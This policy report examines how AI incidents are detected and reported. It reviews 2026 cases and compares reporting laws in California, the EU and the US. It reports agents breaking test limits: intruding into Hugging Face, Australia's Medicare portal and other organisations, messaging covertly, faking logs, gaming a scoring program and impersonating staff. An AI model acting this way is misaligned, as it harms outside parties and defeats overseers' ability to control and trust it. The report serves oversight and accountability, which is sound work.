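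Public sources can reveal a pattern across incidents when the damage is visible. Between February and April 2026, the AI Incident Database added four cases in which AI agents deleted data they should have kept. Two cases involved companies' production databases, one a user's entire drive, and one a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The agents came from at least three product makers, so the cases pointed to a common weakness in how people give agents access to files. However, all four were actual losses, and the near misses before them remain unknown.

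### Whether near misses predict disasters

Sixty near misses are alarming only if some of them could have become disasters. A famous ratio from factory safety offers a way to estimate that risk. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none.

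If one near miss in 300 became a disaster and operators reported a fifth of what they notice, the model would give about an 18% chance of a disaster before the third report. The chance would fall to about 5% if they reported four-fifths. Better reporting would then be very valuable, but these percentages are no more reliable than the one-in-300 ratio they are based on.

Heinrich's ratio has little support. The safety consultant Fred Manuele reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011 and could not find the original data. In 1969, the insurance researcher Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports and arrived at a different ratio, 600 near misses for each serious injury. Such ratios depend on the industry and on what counts as a near miss. Nobody has enough data to calculate one for AI.

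A more serious criticism is that minor accidents and disasters may have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had taken its declining injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe. But preventing slips and falls does little to stop a tower of flammable liquid from overflowing and causing an explosion.

However, a 2004 study of British railways by Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries, and found that the proportions differed significantly for only 3 of 21 types of cause. Near misses on a railway therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to what causes its accidents, regardless of how many near misses occur per accident.

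A reporting system can work without a fixed ratio of minor to serious incidents, as long as they share causes. AI incidents plausibly share causes within some types of failure. An agent that deletes a test database and one that shuts down a hospital's records may both have had too much access and no effective approval step. But a fake celebrity advertisement has almost nothing in common with an attempt to build a biological weapon. Scams and fraud were the largest group in both of the database's batches between February and July 2026, so the total could easily fall because of fewer scams even as more dangerous failures increased. An international body should therefore group near misses by cause and never use the total to measure the risk of disaster.

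### Dangers that hide or give no warning

AI agents might become better at concealing their mistakes as the mistakes grow more dangerous, which is not usually true of pilots. A misaligned agent has a reason to hide its aim, and a more capable one is likely to hide it better. In the model, the share of incidents noticed would then fall as the danger grew.

Suppose near misses double from four to eight a month while the share that operators notice falls from 25% to 5%. If operators report a fifth of the near misses they notice, reports fall by 60%, from 0.2 to 0.08 a month, and a regulator's wait for three reports rises from 15 months to more than three years. Fewer reports are a good sign only if separate evidence shows that operators are still noticing near misses.

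Operators can collect some of that evidence by testing their monitoring. They could instruct an agent to misbehave in 20 harmless ways, without telling the monitoring staff, and count how many attempts the staff catch. Catching five would suggest that d is about 25%. That estimate would be too high if real misbehaviour were harder to spot than staged misbehaviour, which is likely when a model is trying to conceal it. But a drop in the share caught from one model to the next would still be a warning, even if no reports had arrived.

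Some disasters happen without any earlier near misses. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. This was the first American test of a bomb with this type of fuel, so there were no earlier incidents to learn from, but laboratory experiments on the lithium could have revealed the mistake.

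An AI system could similarly cause serious harm when it first gains a new capability, and so could a person whose first attempt to misuse one succeeds. In the model, λ is then zero until the disaster, so better reporting does not shorten the wait. Any warning would have to come from experiments on the capability and from experts who assess the results.

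## The AI incidents of 2026: who found out, how and when

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then, agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had acted without permission on other organisations' systems in at least six other episodes that year. The public did not yet know about any of the six, and the developers discovered at least three of them only later. Developers, victims and journalists have since published enough dates to measure many of the delays in discovery and disclosure.

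### Two months of signals at OpenAI

In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent that could not complete its task during a training run tried to reach the internet and failed. Later that month, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages on an internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent doing both. These events were already incidents because the agents had broken limits OpenAI had set, although they had harmed nobody outside the company.

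On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded the internal service. After a second alert the next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

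Within two days, agents had found a different flaw and were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July and counts 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). It detected and stopped the activity, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

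On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network finally led the company to its agents. That activity had played no part in the attack, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, which connected the two companies' investigations. OpenAI's monitoring had detected misbehaving agents, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish what they had done.

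The breach began on 11 July, about 46 days after the internal team's observation in May and 14 days after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. This is a problem for any reporting system, because the staff who would have had to file a report in June saw no reason to stop the test.

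OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July. That was useful to other users of the software, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents found another flaw. OpenAI had also learned something more important, that agents with an impossible task would keep attacking whatever stood in their way, but no outside organisation heard about this until after the breach.

### What independent investigators added

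OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

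The investigators also corrected the explanation of the agents' motive. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. But according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had found within four hours a way to cheat on every task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that their answers would pass as honest. An engineer who believed the first explanation might have locked away the answers without removing the agents' real motive.

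The investigators published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. That is longer than the 30 days aviation rules allow for a preliminary report, but much shorter than the 17 months Japan took to report on the near collision at Yaizu.

However, OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to 7–13 July, so the investigators did not explain the signals in May and June. An airline cannot choose which days an accident investigation covers. OpenAI had also deactivated the model behind most of the activity, so the investigators could read what its agents had written but could not run experiments on the model. OpenAI could redact their report too, although the investigators stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

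### Incidents found in old records

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing and found that an agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

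By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded an OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government announced it on 24 September, as Coker reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

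*How we will do better for Australia* (2026) contains OpenAI's apology for the breach and for its response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia could have started fixing the weakness with only the address of the affected page, though OpenAI's wish to be thorough is understandable.

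Anthropic also reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and on 30 July disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The review missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth intrusion, from January, while gathering material for METR in August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In all four cases, an outside testing firm had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, although the instructions to Claude described it as a simulation.

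It is still unclear whether anyone could have noticed sooner. In August, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at the testing firm, Irregular, had seen unusual activity before 23 July. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic did not address the question in its reply, so the members asked again, and also asked who was responsible for reading the network logs.

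Two other cases involved online forms. On 18 July a Claude model that was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then and that their website had marked it as spam.

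The other case began when a practice copy of a US visa form failed to load. Claude found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. Claude submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic disclosed both cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), after notifying the agencies and briefing the White House. It judged both cases much less serious than the intrusions.

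### Incidents that outsiders revealed

The public learned of Google's case from the *Wall Street Journal*. In May, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test that Irregular ran. The test featured a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Irregular told Axios that the developers concerned learned of the problem in late July. Google confirmed it publicly only on 18 September, after the *Journal*'s report, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google had contacted the affected companies itself.

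According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google said it had not disclosed the case because it was one of "mistaken identity" and not misalignment, and because the model had stopped once it detected its mistake. This defence has some force, since a model that stops is much less worrying than one that conceals what it did. But neither Google nor Irregular intended Gemini to enter a real company's systems, so the case counts as misalignment if the term includes unintended actions as well as unintended aims. A company that has to report only what it considers misaligned can avoid reporting by choosing the narrower meaning.

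The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found another case in its own tests. It ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 43 times on a cybersecurity exercise, and in nine runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time, and has since stopped doing so. It published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October.

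On 13 November, Epoch AI and the testing firm Trajectory Labs both published accounts of the October incident at Epoch AI. Trajectory had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and pretended to be Epoch AI staff. When Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, they returned to the real one twice. Trajectory admitted that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave.

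Neely (2026) argues in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory was open because it knew Epoch AI would publish. This fits the model of outbreak reporting, in which a government has more reason to report an outbreak that someone else is likely to reveal. Neely acknowledges that both organisations also had reputations to protect, and two reports are too few to show that the method would work on a large company.

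### Two misuse cases from 2025

Developers publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. In its *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025*, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The targets included healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic stopped the operation in July and published its account on 27 August.

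In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger campaign, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The attacks had succeeded in a few cases. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the group's accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It told the public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Some security specialists complained that the report lacked the technical details other organisations would need to search for the same attackers.

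The public waited about two months to hear of the espionage, roughly as long as it waited for Google to confirm the Gemini case. The organisations under attack were warned within days, so the delay was less harmful than it sounds.

### The dates side by side

In this table, "by" marks the latest possible date where the exact date is unclear. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

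| Case | Event | Developer or tester noticed | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 18 September (EU) | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI |
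| Claude's January intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | Not stated | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Late July | By 18 September | Not stated | 18 September | Probably Irregular |
| Claude's visa forms | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
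| Trajectory Labs' agents at Epoch AI | Late October | By 13 November | By 13 November | Not stated | 13 November | Trajectory Labs or Epoch AI |
| Extortion using Claude (misuse) | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Victims received ransom demands | By 27 August 2025 | 27 August 2025 | Anthropic or the victims |
| Espionage using Claude (misuse) | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | By late September 2025 | By late September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |

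Victims were bad at detecting misaligned agents. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, was the only victim that clearly noticed first. Services Australia did not know about the breach for 83 days, nor Philadelphia's police about the false tip for 81. As far as the dates show, journalists did not discover any of these cases by themselves, but one newspaper made Google confirm what it already knew.

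GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI notified the European Union about the Hugging Face incident. The EU's AI Office judged that report insufficient, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

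The next table gives the delays in days for the cases with usable dates. A date given as "late" in a month counts as the 21st or after, and the Hugging Face delay runs from 11 July.

| Case | Detection lag | Disclosure lag to the affected party | Disclosure lag to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 | At least 29 | At least 43 |
| Claude's January intrusion | 182–242 | Up to 39 | 9–39 |
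| Gemini at three companies | 51–91 | Up to 59 | 49–59 |
| False police tip | 65–74 | 7–16 | 9–18 |
| Espionage (misuse) | Unknown | About 10 or less | About 59 |

In most of the misalignment cases, the developer took longer to detect the incident than to disclose it. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been required to tell the affected party within a day of noticing, a deadline similar to WHO's for outbreaks, Services Australia would still have waited up to 55 days instead of 83, and the police at least 66 instead of 81. For Claude's January intrusion, the same rule would have shortened a delay of more than six months by at most 38 days.

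Developers could shorten the detection lag more easily than it appears from these figures, because they already had the evidence. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only because it had kept them. If it had run the same search every week, it would probably have found the January intrusion before the spring. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company of that size, since the first stage filtered the transcripts for simple signs of internet access, leaving 9.2 million for a model to review.

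### Had anyone described these failures beforehand?

Assessments had described the general failure behind most of the misalignment cases, in which agents ignore limits to finish a task. On 1 July, ten days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, the UN panel wrote that evidence of agents violating instructions was growing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In the first week of July, OpenAI had these general warnings and an alert about its own agents, but neither led it to keep the tests closed.

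The Gemini case fits those warnings less well. If Google's account is right, the model mistook a real company for a fictional one, and the solution was to disconnect the test from the internet or choose a better name. A panel of scientists could not have predicted that particular mix-up, but it could have recommended that testing firms check for internet connections before every test.

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered AI-assisted cyberattacks months before Anthropic caught the extortionist. Anthropic hardly needed that warning because it was already watching for such attacks. The warning would have been more useful to a hospital or a ministry deciding how much to spend on its defences.

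### What earlier sharing might have prevented

Several of these incidents followed an earlier one that nobody had noticed or that one company had kept to itself. The middle column of this table contains what is on record, and the last column contains conjecture.

| Case | Earlier warning | What could have been prevented if people had noticed and shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents' activity inside OpenAI from May, and the Medicare breach in June | The attack on Hugging Face |
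| Medicare portal | Agents' unauthorised internet access in May | Possibly the Medicare breach |
| Gemini at three companies | Claude's January intrusion in a test by the same firm | Gemini's intrusions, and a Claude intrusion in June |
| Visa forms and police tip | The first visa form, in May | The police tip and 19 more visa forms |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Public reports on Hugging Face | Nothing more, because the reports were already public |
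| Espionage using Claude | Anthropic's public report on the extortion | Probably nothing more, for the same reason |

Claude's January intrusion is the most convincing example. Irregular confirmed that the Gemini case involved the same security problems as the incidents with other developers' models, and it fixed the known problems within weeks of the developers learning about them. If someone had found the January intrusion in February and told Irregular, the firm would probably have made the same repairs before Gemini's test in May. But an unnamed source told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how the tests should run, so a single repair might not have been enough.

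A reporting system alone would not have prevented the Gemini case, because nobody had anything to report until August. The visa forms are similar, because Anthropic could have changed the test on its own if it had spotted the first one in May. It is unclear when Anthropic noticed that form. If it did so before August, the failure to stop the other 19 would be harder to excuse.

The case that an outside analyst could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face is weaker. An analyst who heard about the alert on 27 June might have asked OpenAI why the test was still running, and would have had two weeks to persuade the company to stop it. But OpenAI's responders already had the facts and made a different judgment. An analyst who also knew about the Medicare breach would have had a much stronger argument, because the breach showed that OpenAI's agents would break into outside systems, but OpenAI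 did not know about it until August.

One disclosure helped people discover other incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the OpenAI incident, developers quickly found similar ones that no one had discovered or disclosed. OpenAI's review led to the discovery of the Medicare breach. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, the public also heard about three Claude intrusions and the UK institute's tests. At least seven episodes had taken place between January and the announcement, and outsiders had heard of only one. If a system had circulated the first case in the spring, it could have prompted these searches months earlier.

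Together, the reports also suggest a common cause, which is that developers are training agents to try too hard. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. OpenAI had trained the model that led the attack on Hugging Face to be highly persistent. The agent in the Medicare portal moved on to a second agency after failing at the first, and Trajectory Labs told its agents never to stop. These cases came from different organisations, and an analyst who saw only one might have blamed a faulty test.

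Publishing this lesson did not ensure that people acted on it in time. OpenAI explained in its August technical report that the agents had behaved worst when a task seemed impossible and they had plenty of time. Two months later, Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task without adequate supervision. Trajectory was testing for misalignment, so it had reason to provoke the behaviour, but it should have been ready for agents to leave the test. Claude submitted most of the visa forms in August, after Anthropic had begun searching for misbehaviour and disclosed its first three intrusions.

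### The traces that misuse and misalignment leave

Misuse usually has a victim, and the person responsible needs an account with the developer or a copy of a model. The extortionist's victims received ransom demands. The spies had good reason to hide, but their requests passed through Anthropic's systems, where Anthropic could compare them with other customers' requests. Developers also have less reason to conceal misuse, since reporting that they caught a spy makes their monitoring look good. They still choose which cases to publish, so threat reports probably overrepresent the attacks they stopped.

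An international system would help less with this kind of misuse than with misalignment, because developers, victims and police already exchange information about cybercrime. It could still help when a criminal banned by one company moves to another company's model. Neither developer would see the whole campaign, but each could recognise its part if the other shared what it knew.

Models that anyone can download and run privately leave a much larger gap, because misuse may go unnoticed until it causes damage. To compensate, Matias and Zhang propose extending incident reporting beyond the model's developer to the whole supply chain. A cloud provider or the maker of an agent might notice misuse that the developer cannot see, although neither would see a model running on a criminal's own computer.

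Misaligned agents inside a laboratory, like those that left messages at OpenAI in May, may have no victims. Even when agents reached outside organisations, those organisations often noticed nothing. But the developer usually has a nearly complete record of what such an agent did. An incident-reporting system could therefore give earlier and more specific warnings of misalignment than an assessment, but only if developers search their records and report what they find. Hoefer explains that the US government's October guidance calls these cases "control incidents", a term that covers an agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside the developer is affected.

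### Warnings from deliberate tests

Researchers also discover dangers by looking for them. In June 2026 a team at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. The worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang consider the worm more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had released it, so there would have been no reason to include it in an incident register. A panel writing an assessment could use the result immediately, and a government could ask how well hospitals would withstand such an attack.

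Both approaches depend on this kind of testing. Assessments rely on experiments for evidence of dangers that have not yet caused harm, and an incident system benefits because testers provoke failures that would otherwise first appear in ordinary use. PBS reported that when Anthropic disclosed the first three intrusions, it defended its testing by saying that developers test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do.

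But tests also caused most of the misalignment incidents of 2026. OpenAI, Irregular, the UK institute and Trajectory Labs were all testing models when agents affected outsiders, and at least some of those tests ran with the usual safeguards off. Testing without safeguards can overstate how often the released versions, which have them, would misbehave. Tests can also understate it if a model recognises that it is being tested. Epoch AI has proposed that testing firms get informed consent beforehand, monitor the agents throughout and publish a full report afterwards. In the Irregular cases, active monitoring would have been the most useful of these measures, because the first known intrusion happened in January and the developers did not learn of the problem until late July.

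## Deciding what must be reported and how fast

Laws on reporting AI incidents already existed when the incidents of 2026 became public, but none clearly covered an agent that leaves a test and enters someone else's computers. The gaps come from choices that anyone writing a reporting rule must make: which events count, at which stage of a model's development or use, who reports them and to whom, how soon, and what evidence the reporter keeps.

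### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It obliges developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
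4. a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that only the deception clause applies without confirmed harm.

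The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

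The deception clause is the one that might have applied. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this exclusion covers OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking. OpenAI could still have argued that the faked logs did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Developers make this judgment first, and the state may never hear about the cases they decide not to report. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

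State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the attack would have been covered by an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of controls, even if nobody was hurt. Wiener is probably right, although a developer could have disputed that case too, because the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm.

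The attack changed some positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten California's 15-day deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, and no breakout so far has clearly met it, according to Fischer and Presta. A shorter deadline helps little if hardly any event triggers it. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must also publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary will cover few incidents unless developers have reported some that the public does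 not know about.

### Europe's wider definition

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
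- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This covers much smaller harms than California's law, since a single death is enough. But it still depends on harm, so Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though it is not binding. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also includes serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

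The clause on fundamental rights has a different weakness, in that few engineers could apply it during an incident. Gomez and colleagues observe that a developer would first have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in its own data.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before release, according to The Next Web (October 2026), but this is disputed. If the lawyers are right, the European rule has a larger gap than SB 53, which covers models that a developer uses only internally.

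Accounts of the Commission's response differ. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Fischer and Presta most likely meant preliminary questions, since The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

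### Definitions that do not depend on harm

In October 2026 three American agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes, without instruction, against its operator's limits or oversight, whether during development, evaluation or use. The action does not have to cause harm. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

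The following table applies each definition, as if it had been in force, to three events from 2026.

| Definition | Agents' activity inside OpenAI, May | Attack on Hugging Face, July | Claude's visa forms, May and August |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | No, according to California officials | No |
| EU AI Act, wording of the law | No | Disputed | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably not | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
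| US agencies' control incident | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| US agencies' control near miss | Yes, for the failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May | Already an incident | Already an incident |

Only the American agencies' definitions cover the activity in May, which gave the earliest warning. If OpenAI had followed them at the time, it would have had a near miss to report two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The definitions less clearly cover the visa forms, because they require "significant" actions and an incomplete form that no official processes may not qualify. But the agencies list unauthorised interactions with outsiders as an example of a control incident, and Claude sent 20 unwanted forms to the real website.

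These practices are voluntary, and the agencies leave a common severity score to future work, so each company decides what is significant. The definition also excludes most misuse. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count as a control incident. An international body concerned with misuse as well as misalignment would need a second definition for such attacks.

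### Who reports, and who is told

The state laws require developers to report, but other organisations sometimes know about an incident first, as Hugging Face did. SB 53 lets members of the public submit reports, but the state must review only those from developers and "may" review the rest, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The agencies' practices are also meant for organisations that evaluate agents, and may apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies advise such organisations to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders.

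SB 53's reporting duty applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An expert group that Newsom convened after the 2024 veto had warned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics, such as its number of employees, and suggested that training compute might be the best option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Computing power is easy to measure, but as training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold could do as much damage as one above it. A rule about agents could instead apply to anyone who runs them with access to other people's systems.

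Who should receive a report depends on its purpose. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments for prevention. California's SB 53 provides for formal notices, keeps them out of public records, and lets the state pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It doesn't list foreign governments or international bodies, so an international system might receive nothing from California, where several of the leading developers are based, unless lawmakers extend the list.

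SB 53 also does not require a developer to notify an organisation that the developer's AI agent has harmed. The American practices list coordination with affected parties as a separate step, before notifying the government. That order is sensible because a website's owner, unlike a regulator, can fix a vulnerability in the site.

### Deadlines and the first report

SB 53 gives companies 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", which the code of practice sets at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The White House's AI task force has demanded immediate disclosure. Such a demand works only if companies know which events it covers and when the time for reporting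 begins.

OpenAI had recorded its breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August and told Services Australia on 10 September. The table shows when it would have had to do so if Australia had applied each of these deadlines.

| Deadline after discovery | Latest date for notice | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (SB 53) | 27 August | 14 |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 |
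| 72 hours (RAISE Act and SB 315) | 15 August | 26 |
| 24 hours (SB 53, imminent danger) | 13 August | 28 |

Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours gains 12 days, and shortening it further to 24 hours gains only two more. That makes 72 hours a reasonable general limit, with 24 hours for dangers that are still unfolding, such as an agent still active on someone else's network.

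A short deadline is workable only if the first report can be incomplete. OpenAI delayed telling Australia partly because it wanted to finish investigating. Under the EU code, a developer sends an initial report, an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. SB 53 requires even less at first: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but is not required to.

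### The evidence to keep

California's short form has no field for the model's name. That is acceptable in a first notice, but investigators need much more information, preserved before anyone knows which parts matter. For instance, investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no working copy of the main model to test.

A useful rule would require developers to preserve certain evidence as soon as they suspect an incident: the agents' transcripts, instructions and permissions, the network records, and a working copy of the model. Since the agents had faked some of their logs, developers should store the records where agents cannot change them. Developers that sign the EU code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

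The American agencies' practices include collecting and retaining evidence, but the details are not yet settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's term for AI.)

### How many countries cover near misses

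Two surveys from 2026 suggest that few countries have anything better. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey treats the two as one indicator, so fewer countries could have a working system for near misses.

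*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines legal texts from 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. Earlier research had found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires near misses to be reported, and the same gap recurred across the sample.

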